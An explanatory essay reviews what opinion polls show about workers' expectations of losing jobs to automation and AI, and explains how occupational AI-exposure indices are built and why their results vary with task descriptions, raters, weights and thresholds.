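The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, telephoned 2,001 adults in June and July 2015. Smith (2016), in *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, reports that 65% expected robots and computers to do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years. Yet 80% of workers thought their own job would definitely or probably still exist in its current form in 50 years, and 18% thought it would not.

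If workers answered the first question as the whole public did, at least 45% of them gave both answers (65 + 80 − 100). The two answers are consistent, because each worker could expect machines to take over other people's work. But if everyone in the 80% is right about their own job, machines can replace at most a fifth of today's workers.

Pew found the same gap in later polls. The figures in the second row of the table come from Fortune (2017), and those in the third row come from the Aspen Institute, a think tank.

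| Pew poll | Expect it for jobs in general | Expect it for their own job | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, within 50 years | 65% | 18% | 47 |
| 2017, in the coming decades | 77% | 30% | 47 |
| Later poll, by 2050 | 82% | 37% | 45 |

Both sets of answers rose by nearly 20 points, but a change in the question's wording may explain part of the rise. In 2015 Pew asked workers whether their job would exist in its current form. In the later poll it asked whether machines would do much of the type of work they do, which could happen without the job disappearing.

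Over a decade, past data better support workers who think their own jobs are safe than those who fear losing them. In Handel's figures for 1999–2018, only 9% of jobs were in occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Workers' answers about their own jobs are much less useful as 50-year forecasts, since a worker aged 30 in 2015 will be 80 when the forecast period ends.

Workers in 2015 were also less worried about losing their jobs to machines than about the four other causes of job loss Pew asked about. Of those surveyed, 26% were at least somewhat concerned about bad management, 22% about a shrinking industry, 20% about cheaper workers, 13% about keeping up with technical skills and 11% about machines. The share concerned about machines was 17% among manual workers and 5% among other workers.

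### Older polls, and which of them anyone can score

In 1965 the pollster Louis Harris asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. According to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 8% said yes and more than three quarters said it would make no difference. Politicians and commentators had publicly worried about automation for years, but few workers seem to have shared the worry. The answers describe a feeling, so they can't be scored as a forecast.

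The Canadian government commissioned a fuller survey, reported in Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972). In June 1971 interviewers put a list of statements about computers to 1,030 people. About 71% agreed that computers would cause unemployment. Women were more likely to agree than men (78% against 62%), and blue-collar workers more likely than professionals and managers (74% against 60%). Respondents already expected more change in society than in their own lives, with 36% expecting computers to change society entirely or a great deal and 11% expecting that much change in their own life.

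Americans in the same decade gave a more optimistic answer to a differently worded statement. In a survey printed in Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, 62.5% of 300 adults agreed that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated. Canadians and Americans may have held different views, but the results may also differ because people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, published about a decade after the North American research, reported much concern among Australians that computers would put people out of work.

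Polls that ask about a set number of years are more recent. Ipsos' *Americans Getting Less Concerned, More Upbeat About Automation* reports that in August 2018, 32% of employed Americans expected machines to do their job in 20 years. Rugaber (2017), an Associated Press reporter, describes a poll by the AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 57% thought a machine was unlikely to replace them or someone in their household within ten years.

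| Poll | Claim | Answer | When anyone could score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1971 | Computers will cause unemployment | 71% agreed | Never: no date, no amount |
| US, 1970s | Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | 62.5% of adults agreed | Never: no date |
| Pew, 2015 | Machines will do much of today's work within 50 years | 65% expected it | 2065, if someone defines "much" |
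| AP-NORC, 2017 | A machine will replace me or a household member within ten years | 57% thought it unlikely | Late 2027 |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Machines will do my job in 20 years | 32% expected it | 2038 |

None of these forecasts can be checked yet, and two never will be. The Pew wording is also a problem because "work currently done by humans" means today's tasks, so the 65% could turn out to be right even if everyone has a job doing something else.

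The AP-NORC poll's forecast period ends first, but official statistics can't be used to check its respondents' predictions because nobody counts households that have lost a job to a machine. A pollster would have to ask again in 2027. If few households reported such a loss, the majority would have been right, but this would be weak evidence of foresight, since most people keep their jobs whatever the technology. A better test would be whether the people who thought replacement likely lost their jobs more often than the others, which would require surveying the same people again.

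### Do workers know who will lose a job?

Economists have compared workers' expectations of losing their jobs, for any reason, with what later happened to them. They use panel studies, in which interviewers return to the same people for years. The US Health and Retirement Study, for example, covers people over 50 and their spouses. Its interviewers ask workers for the percentage chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months, and at the next interview they find out who lost theirs.

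Workers' answers do predict who loses a job. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that they helped explain later job losses even after controlling for demographic factors associated with job loss. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used data from 1992 to 2013 and counted only involuntary losses. Even after controlling for industry, occupation, wage, age and years in the job, he found that workers knew something about their risk that these factors did not capture. One company stopped selling private job-loss insurance in 2009 after about a year, and industry consultants attributed this to customers knowing their own situation better than the insurer did.

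In *Job insecurity and wages*, Campbell, Carruth and colleagues (2007) found that fear of unemployment predicted later unemployment, even after accounting for observable facts. Dickerson and Green (2012), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, found that workers' answers predicted job loss better on numerical scales than on scales that used words such as "likely".

Workers' answers can show who is more likely to lose a job but misjudge how many will. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers, 100 put their chance of losing their job at 50%, and 15 of them lose it. The other 900 put their chance at 5%, and 45 of them lose theirs. The more worried workers were three times as likely to lose their jobs, but the group's estimates implied 95 losses, and there were 60.

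The evidence is mixed on whether workers overestimate their chance of losing their job. Dickerson and Green found that employees do so on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Dickerson and Green (2009) add that employees underestimate how hard it would be to find another job as good. American workers have recently, if anything, underestimated their chance of losing their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly asks consumers how likely they are to lose their job within 12 months, and Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compared the answers with a large government survey of households. In 2024 workers put the chance at 13% on average, while the actual rate was 16%. Forecasters therefore have no standard discount to apply to workers' fears.

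Hendren did not treat workers' estimates of their chance of losing their job as true probabilities, because many people answer exactly 0. Taken literally, that answer means they would bet any sum on keeping their job.

His estimate of when workers learn about a coming job loss matters more for forecasts of automation. He calculated that they get about 80% of their information in the last year before the loss, and only about 10% in the year before that. Presumably they notice things like falling orders, a new manager or a rumour, which are signs of what will happen soon. When workers are asked about the next 10 or 20 years, they have little private knowledge to draw on, so their answers are opinions about technology.

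### What workers expect from AI

Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 Americans in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. From the second wave on, they asked workers how likely they were, as a percentage, to lose their jobs to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

An average probability of 20% does not mean that 20% of workers expect to lose their jobs, because a minority of high answers pulls the average up. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, so the rest must have averaged between about 33% and 38%. This helps to reconcile the survey with a summer 2026 poll by Ipsos and the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that only 4% of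 white workers and 12% of Black workers in that poll expected AI to replace their job.

Workers' average estimate of a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years looks too high. That is about 10.6% a year (1 − √0.8), or four fifths of the 13% that the New York Fed's respondents gave for all causes of job loss combined. The two groups answered in different years, but the more likely explanation is that people give a higher number when the question names a frightening cause. If workers were right on average, about 32 million Americans would lose a job to AI by March 2028. The American executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected a loss of nearly 2 million jobs over three years, and employees expected a gain of 0.5%.

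Hartley and colleagues argue that the fears have not come true, since layoffs had not risen significantly in the occupations more exposed to AI by late 2025. That is a fair description of the labour market so far, but it is too early to judge the workers' two-year forecasts. The earliest answers, collected from AI users in early 2025, cover a period ending in 2027. The survey first included all workers in March 2026, and those answers cover the period to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether workers are forecasting correctly or misreading their own experience.

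They also write that 20% slightly exceeds the two-year rate of job loss from all causes. This is hard to reconcile with a one-year rate of 16%. If workers faced the same risk in the second year, 29% would lose a job over two years. The two-year rate could be below 20% only if most of the second year's losses fell on people who had already lost a job in the first.

Americans are more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an April 2025 poll in which 56% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities and 13% thought it would increase them, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. The gap may be narrowing. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI grew during 2025 across industries,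 age groups and levels of education, although most still expected AI to restructure jobs more than eliminate them.

### Asking workers what AI has already done

Workers should be better at reporting what has happened to their jobs than at predicting what will happen. Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the YouGov poll in which about 3% of employed Americans said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* also reports that about 6% said they had gotten a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion related to it.

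The 3% figure omits anyone who lost work to AI and had not found another job, because everyone in the sample was employed. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time, so even if AI had cost every unemployed person their job, the share would be about 7% of the labour force. That rough ceiling still leaves out people who had stopped looking for work. The headline in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) gave the figure as 3% "of workers", without mentioning that the sample included only people with jobs.

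Mistaken answers can also inflate a figure this small. If one in a hundred of the people who had lost nothing to AI ticked "yes" by mistake, they would account for about a third of the 3%. Another 3% to 4% were not sure. Three percent of some 160 million American workers is nearly 5 million people, about 25 times the AI-related cuts Challenger counted for 2025 and the first 11 months of 2026. Challenger's count is certainly too low, because many small firms cut staff without announcing it, but a gap of that size suggests some respondents were too ready to blame AI.

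Workers who lose their jobs may not be able to tell whether automation was the reason. An employer who cites restructuring may have bought software to do the work, while one who cites AI may be cutting jobs because it lost a customer. Dixon makes the same point and adds that members of YouGov's panel chose to join it, so they may differ from randomly selected workers.

Two other polls questioned people who had lost a job. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* covers 139 Americans who lost theirs in the year to August 2025. Gallup put the question to workers who had been laid off in its February 2026 survey, and let them answer in their own words. 4 Corner Resources, a recruitment firm, reports the result.

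| Poll | Who answered | Question | Blamed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2026 | Employed adults | Have you lost a job due to AI since 2023? | 3% |
| Verasight, 2025 | People who had lost a job in the past year | Did AI or automation play a role? | 13% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Laid-off workers | Why did you lose your job? | 1% |

The first row is a share of workers and the other two are shares of job losses, so they can't be compared directly. If 16% of workers lose a job in a year, Verasight's 13% means that AI contributed to job loss for about 2% of workers a year. Only 4% of its respondents said AI had replaced their role outright, or about 0.6% of workers. YouGov's 3%, spread over three and a half years, is a little under 1% a year. These are rough estimates, and the Verasight poll has a margin of error of ten percentage points.

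Verasight's 13% and Gallup's 1% are comparable, and the wording of the questions explains much of the difference. Verasight asked whether AI had played any part. Gallup did not suggest any causes and counted only the main reason, and laid-off workers most often cited restructuring (15%), budget cuts (11%) and the economy (11%). Some of that restructuring may have involved AI, so the 1% is probably too low.

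Asking workers about other people's jobs can instead overstate losses. In 2008, 16% of full-time workers who used a computer told the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, that they had heard of automation replacing jobs at their workplace in the past three years. If an office of 200 lost one job, all 200 workers could report it.

### How wording and news move the answers

Much of the apparent change in public fear comes from pollsters asking different questions. In 2015 Pew found 11% of workers concerned about losing their job to machines, but it listed machines beside four other threats, which may have made them look smaller. Ipsos found 35% worried in 2017 and 26% in 2018, and Gallup found 15% in 2021. In Morning Consult's *Americans -- Especially Democrats, High Earners and the Highly Educated -- Are Warming Up*, which used the same question throughout, the share of adults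 who thought they were likely to lose their job to automation stayed at about one in five from 2018.

Polls of concern also produce higher figures than polls of expectation. Allwork.Space (2025) reports that 71% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos in August 2025 that they were concerned AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". A person can be concerned about something they think has a one in five chance of happening. For Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), interviewers described a future in which machines do many human jobs, and 72% of people were worried about it and 33% enthusiastic. *I Object, Your Honor* (2017), from ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, accused Pew of asking leading questions. The 72% is not a forecast, because people were reacting to a future that Pew had supplied, and the complaint has some force if anyone reads it as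 one.

Surveys that ask about effects of technology other than job loss get different responses. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) covers more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, and more of them saw potential benefits than potential drawbacks for their safety, comfort, pay and autonomy.

Poll results can also change when others report them. Pew found that 65% of respondents expected machines to do "much of the work", but American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described them as thinking robots will be "the primary workers".

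News changes workers' answers even when the question stays the same. The share of workers who told Gallup they worried about technology replacing them rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, according to America's New Majority Project's *Replaced by a Machine?* ChatGPT came out between the two polls. Workers without degrees had always been more anxious, but Gallup's Lydia Saad told Marketplace (2023) that the increase came almost exclusively from college graduates, which she attributed to ChatGPT. Firms had barely begun to use the software, so few graduates can have been reacting to layoffs. In the Ipsos polls, by contrast, worry fell by nine points in a year, although robots had not become less capable.

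Hartley and colleagues found that, among workers in the same broad occupation, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of their chance of losing their job. People who used AI for programming were more fearful than those who used it for writing. Workers may become more fearful as they learn what AI can do, or fearful workers may use it more to keep up. A survey that asks each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

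### What polls are good for

Polls about job loss can help forecast household spending even if they forecast the losses themselves badly. Hendren found that households cut their food spending by 2.7% one to two years before a job loss, while their earnings were unchanged, and that spouses became more likely to start work. Fear of AI could have similar effects whether or not the layoffs come. Stephens, however, found that spending fell after a job loss by about as much whether or not the household had expected it.

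Fear of losing a job may also affect pay. Economists in many countries suspect that insecure workers are slower to ask for a raise. Foster and Guttmann (2018) found in *Job security perceptions and its effect on wage growth* that Australians in occupations at higher risk of automation feel less secure in their jobs.

Polls work best for measuring what people are doing now, because respondents don't have to guess about the future. Hartley and colleagues put the percentage of American workers using generative AI at work in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025, broadly in line with two separate surveys. Users came disproportionately from the occupations that researchers had scored as most exposed. Forecasters can use the overall figure to check how far adoption has progressed.

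## How exposure indices are built

Researchers build exposure scores, such as those that Hartley and colleagues compared with workers' use of AI, by choosing a description of each occupation's work, a judge of what machines can do, a rule for adding up the judgements and, usually, a threshold for "high risk". A different choice at any of these steps can change a headline figure several-fold, even if the technology stays the same.

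### Describing the work

Most American indices start from O*NET. A 2023 version lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations, and 2,087 broader activities that occupations can share. Raters save a lot of time by judging activities instead of tasks, but they lose detail. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both gambling cage workers, who cash cheques in person, and online merchants, who can complete the whole transaction on a computer. This example comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which introduced what became the most widely used index of exposure to language models.

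Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations. With machine-learning researchers at Oxford, they labelled 70 of 702 occupations as automatable or not, depending on whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the occupation's tasks given enough data. They described every occupation using nine O*NET variables that they thought captured what was hard to automate: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. They used these variables and the 70 labels to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, and then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 held 47% of American jobs.

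Telemarketers scored 0.99 because their O*NET profile closely resembles those of occupations the Oxford group had labelled automatable. The score does not mean that a telemarketer has a 99% chance of losing the job.

Labelling a whole occupation assumes that everyone in it does the same tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 0.98, but Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn found that only 24% of those clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They used an international OECD survey of adult skills, in which workers report their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with American workers' tasks, then calculated a score for each worker. Only 9% of American jobs scored above 0.7. In a 2017 follow-up, they used the same data but gave everyone in an occupation the same score, and the share rose to 38%. Most of the drop from Frey and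 Osborne's 47% to 9% therefore comes from letting tasks vary within occupations.

In 2018 two OECD economists, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, matched the original 70 labels to the tasks that Canadian workers reported in the same survey. They applied the result to 32 countries, where 14% of jobs scored above 0.7.

All three figures depend on the same 70 judgements, which the Oxford group made around 2013. The lower figures do not come from a more cautious view of the technology, and any mistake the group made about what machines could do affects all three.

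Indices that add up tasks also assume that an occupation is the sum of its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues concede that task lists may omit skills that people need but nobody writes down, and that some tasks can't start until others are finished. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the lists misrepresent how people work.

### Judging what machines can do

Economists who study computers have often let a theory do the judging. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules. Autor and David Dorn later turned this into a score, routine task intensity:

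RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Autor and Dorn's index rates how much routine, manual and abstract work an occupation involves, then subtracts the natural logarithms of the manual and abstract ratings from that of the routine rating. An invented clerical job with ratings of 8 for routine, 2 for manual and 2 for abstract work scores ln(8) − ln(2) − ln(2), or 0.69. A technical job with the same routine and manual ratings but 8 for abstract work scores −0.69. Because the index compares kinds of work, a job with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 also scores 0.69, although its routine rating is a quarter of the clerical job's. Autor and Dorn called the third of jobs with the highest scores routine-intensive.

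Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford, built his exposure index from patents. His program picked out pairs of verbs and nouns in the titles of AI patents, such as "diagnose disease", and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores highly if many patents describe something like it, and an occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. The index reflects what firms were trying to build, whether or not it worked. The patents predate ChatGPT, so they cover an earlier kind of AI.

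Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) started from ten applications of AI on which researchers track progress with benchmarks, including image recognition, translation and strategy games. They asked online gig workers how closely each application related to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as written comprehension. Adding up the answers gives each ability an exposure score A. An occupation's score is then

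Σ (A × level × importance) / Σ (level × importance)

where level and importance are O*NET's ratings of how much of each ability the occupation needs. Suppose a job uses only two abilities. Written comprehension has an exposure of 0.8 and a combined weight of 6, and finger dexterity has an exposure of 0.2 and a weight of 2. The job scores (4.8 + 0.4) / 8, or 0.65. No one in this process considers whether a machine could do any particular task.

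Eloundou and colleagues asked about tasks directly. Their raters put each one into one of three classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time, with no loss of quality.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of a language model could.

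Some of the raters had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, where most of the research team worked. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately rated every task. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their human raters came from a narrow range of occupations and could misjudge unfamiliar work, and that the 50% cut-off for time saved is somewhat arbitrary.

The human and GPT-4 ratings agreed about direct exposure for 80.8% of tasks. Chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, because each set of ratings put only about 15% of tasks in that class. The figures imply that GPT-4 confirmed only about a third of the tasks that people had marked as directly exposed. The two sets of ratings are also not fully independent, because the researchers adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its answers came closer to a sample of their own. Agreement improved when they combined the classes and averaged over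 whole occupations.

These ways of judging produce different lists of vulnerable jobs. According to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief that compares indices, earlier measures of computerisation and automation classed lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs as vulnerable, while recent measures of AI capability class analysts, managers and administrators that way.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that some recent indices barely measure AI. Two of them, Felten's score and Eloundou's GPT-4 score, in effect largely separate office work from physical work. Across 773 occupations, Felten's score had a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with one of manual ability. For Eloundou's score, the correlations were 0.70 and −0.83. The AI applications behind Felten's score were also nearly interchangeable, since a single factor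 accounted for about 88% of the variation among them.

It is partly right that office jobs score higher, because language models work with text. But remote work or a slump in hiring at technology firms also affects office jobs more than others, so researchers looking for AI's effects cannot separate them from these other causes using the scores alone. Rai found that the link between each score and wages changed sign after he controlled for cognitive content.

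Webb's patent score avoids this problem, since its correlation with cognitive content is only 0.13. But it is also almost uncorrelated with Felten's score (0.03) and Eloundou's (−0.03), so it either measures something quite different or measures AI exposure badly. Rai points out that nobody has tested which is true. A forecaster who averages Webb's score with the others is probably combining measures of two different things.

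### Adding the tasks up

Once every task has a rating, the researcher must decide how much each rating counts. Eloundou and colleagues calculated three versions of their score, which differ only in how much credit they give tasks that need added software. For example, an occupation might have 20 tasks, of which 4 are directly exposed (E1), 8 are exposed only with added software (E2) and 8 are not exposed.

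| Credit for the 8 software-dependent tasks | Name | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | alpha | 4 / 20 | 0.20 |
| Half | beta | (4 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 | 0.40 |
| Full | zeta | (4 + 8) / 20 | 0.60 |

Eloundou and colleagues prefer beta, which gives half weight to tasks that need extra software, because someone has to pay for that software before it can save any time. Beta therefore combines two kinds of exposure, though readers often take it for a share of tasks. An occupation with 20 tasks could score 0.40 because 8 are directly exposed and the rest are not exposed, or because 16 depend on software no one has yet written. Workers in those two occupations would feel the effects at very different times.

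In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available AI models rate 18,796 tasks against a rubric updated for 2026. Their ratings differed most from Eloundou's on tasks that needed software integration. With half credit for those tasks, their index, adjusted to fit observed use of Anthropic's Claude models, counted fewer exposed workers than Eloundou's, but with no credit it counted more. They argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because the choice depends on how much unrealised potential should count today. A forecaster with a particular date in mind can choose the weight a little better, by estimating how much of the software will be in use by then.

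The tasks can also carry unequal weights. O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues counted core tasks double. If 10 of the 20 tasks in the example are core, beta could range from 0.30, when the exposed tasks are mostly supplemental, to 0.50, when they are mostly core. These weights don't measure how long a task takes. When Eloundou and colleagues ignored task importance, barbers had fairly high exposure, presumably because keeping records and ordering supplies counted as much as cutting hair.

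The Pew Research Center weighted work activities by importance. For mechanical drafters, the importance ratings came to 2.16 for low-exposure activities, 2.88 for medium and 3.28 for high, so high-exposure activities made up 39% of the job's total importance (3.28 / 8.32). Mouchel and colleagues instead estimated each task's share of working time from O*NET survey answers on how often workers do it. Time shares are closer to what a forecaster needs because an employer saves wages in proportion to time, but a task that workers do often may still take little time.

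### Setting the threshold for "high risk"

Exposure scores run from 0 to 1, but researchers usually report the share of jobs above some threshold because it makes a better headline. Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings put 3% of American workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed if tasks that are exposed only with additional software get no credit, about 19% if those tasks get half credit, and up to 49% if they get full credit. The ratings and the threshold are the same for all three figures.

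The choice of cut-off matters more when many scores lie near it. Frey and Osborne's classifier put most jobs near one extreme or the other, with only 19% between 0.3 and 0.7, so lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 could add at most 19 points to their 47%. In the OECD's estimates, 14% of jobs were above 0.7 and another 32% were between 0.5 and 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have given 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure. The fall from 47% to 14% that newspapers reported was therefore partly a result of how the scores were spread around an arbitrary cut-off.

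Thresholds also magnify disagreement between raters. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine AI models rate work activities for 25 groups of British occupations and combined the ratings with British workers' reports of how important each activity was. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. Yet the models ranked jobs similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair. If many jobs score just below the threshold, a rater that gives slightly higher ratings overall can move all of them above it without changing their order. Henseke and colleagues therefore used only the rankings in their analysis.

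### When AI models do the rating

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most recent researchers have used Eloundou's GPT-4 scores instead. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced how policy work came to apply those scores to other years and countries, often without mentioning the limitations listed in the original paper. The scores have stayed the same since 2023, although AI models have changed a great deal.

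Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how exposure scores change when another model does the rating. They gave GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 the Eloundou rubric and the same O*NET task descriptions, then compared the results with the original GPT-4 scores. Exposure estimates ranged from 14% with Gemini to 51% with Claude, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%.

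Accounts of the study differ on what the 14% and 51% measure. Michelle Yin, its lead author, described them in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) as shares of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* instead describes them as the range for the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, and gives a wider range, 3% to 51%, for the share of high-risk occupations. The paper's abstract reports the 3.6-fold gap as a difference in average exposure, which fits the university's version. Either way, the estimate varies widely depending on which model produces it.

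The models' scores differed most for white-collar jobs. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed by GPT-4's scores, just over 50% by GPT-5's and 80% by Claude's. Claude's scores were also high for jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini's were very low. A gap that large suggests that the models applied different definitions of what counts as doing a manager's task.

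Yin and colleagues then used each set of scores to estimate AI's effect on employment. They compared changes in employment between more and less exposed workers and places, keeping the data and method the same. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold with the choice of rater. For counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment, while another gave a rise too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. A researcher could therefore find job losses, or fail to find them, depending on which model produced the scores.

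The choice of AI rater sometimes matters less than the kind of index. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) runs the same employment regression with each of six exposure measures. The four measures from language models and Felten's index all gave negative and statistically significant coefficients, between −0.197 and −0.262. Webb's index gave a coefficient of 0.023, which was indistinguishable from zero.

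Newer models also agree more closely in some tests. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models released in 2026, from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, apply one rubric to 17,951 tasks. Their average exposure scores across occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, and they ranked occupations in nearly the same order. The rubric was different from Eloundou's, so the agreement may be due to a clearer rubric rather than better models. Henseke and colleagues found that running the same model again barely changed its ranking, but switching between versions from one company changed it as much as switching companies. Comparing only the current model from each company can therefore understate how much results depend on the choice of model.

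GPT-5 rated jobs as about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. Some of that rise must reflect real progress, since newer models are trained on more text about what AI can do. But the Financial Times notes that the scores from GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, came closest to how people use AI. Its journalists suggest that the newer models' scores may better match usage in 2028, which nobody can check yet.

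Yin and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the method is circular because researchers use the technology they are studying to measure its own reach. A model that overestimates its own abilities will overestimate exposure, and a forecaster has no independent measure to correct it. They recommend that researchers report results from several models. Henseke and colleagues estimate that averaging nine raters raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96, but averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. If all nine learned from the same mistaken articles about which jobs AI will take, the average will contain the same mistake.

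### Counting what people use AI for

Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, counts tasks in conversations with its Claude models, but it still depends partly on judgment. Mouchel and colleagues explain how it works. A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and has a beta of at least 0.5 in Eloundou's scores. Tasks that meet both conditions score from 0.5, if people use Claude as an aid, to 1, if they hand the task over. Anthropic then averages the task scores, weighting each by its share of working time, which Claude estimates.

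Suppose an occupation has three tasks that take up 50%, 30% and 20% of the working day. Workers hand the first to Claude, use it to help with the second and never use it for the third. Observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

The second test makes the measure less independent than its name suggests. Tasks that Eloundou's ratings classed as impossible for a language model accounted for 3% of Claude use. The measure scores these tasks as zero, although their presence in the usage data is direct evidence that the ratings were wrong. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a score built partly from theoretical exposure cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption.

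A score of zero is also ambiguous. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had a positive score. For the rest, AI may not help, workers may not have tried it, or they may use a rival product. Lawyers, for example, often use specialised legal software that Anthropic's logs do not cover.

The logs also overrepresent some occupations and underrepresent others. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations produced 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of use by business customers, but account for 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and produced 0.7% of conversations. A score based on such logs therefore reflects both how useful AI is for an occupation and how many of its members are Anthropic's customers.

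Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's score ten times, changing the source of the conversations but keeping the same task ratings, workers and statistical method. The estimated effect of exposure on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed lost an estimated 0.12 percentage points of employment with the earliest consumer data and 0.22 with the latest. Using conversations from Anthropic's business customers instead of its consumers reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that allowed the comparison.

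They then corrected for the uneven mix of occupations in the logs by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of jobs. Computer occupations' share of consumer conversations is about nine times their share of jobs, so their scores fall by about nine tenths. This correction shrank the estimated employment effect by 93% for Claude, leaving it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole.

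The correction probably goes too far. Programmers may appear so often in the logs partly because AI is more useful for writing code than for preparing food, and dividing by their share of conversations removes that real difference along with the effect of who happens to subscribe. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as two ends of a range. That range contains the true effect only if the remaining bias, from which tasks users bring to Claude, is in the same direction as the bias they removed.

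Combining data from different AI platforms improves an exposure index only a little. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages a score from Claude conversations with one from ChatGPT. The Claude score gives 17,659 tasks equal weight, while the ChatGPT score weights 41 broad activities by their importance to the job. The average depends less on one company's customers, but it still leaves out workers who use neither product.

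Surveys can reach those workers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked a national sample of American workers which of their occupation's ten most important activities they regularly did, and which of those they used generative AI for. They compared the answers with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

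Bick and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the software that sorts conversations into tasks, which usually cannot identify the user's occupation. It classifies both a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper under "edit written materials or documents". More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell into that category, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey. Occupations whose O*NET lists include these broad tasks therefore look more exposed than they are.

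Depending on the index, theoretical exposure scores accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations in the survey. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills, while people with a lot of freedom in how they work tended to use it more. Self-reports can be wrong because workers may forget or hide their use, but they include people who never use a chatbot.

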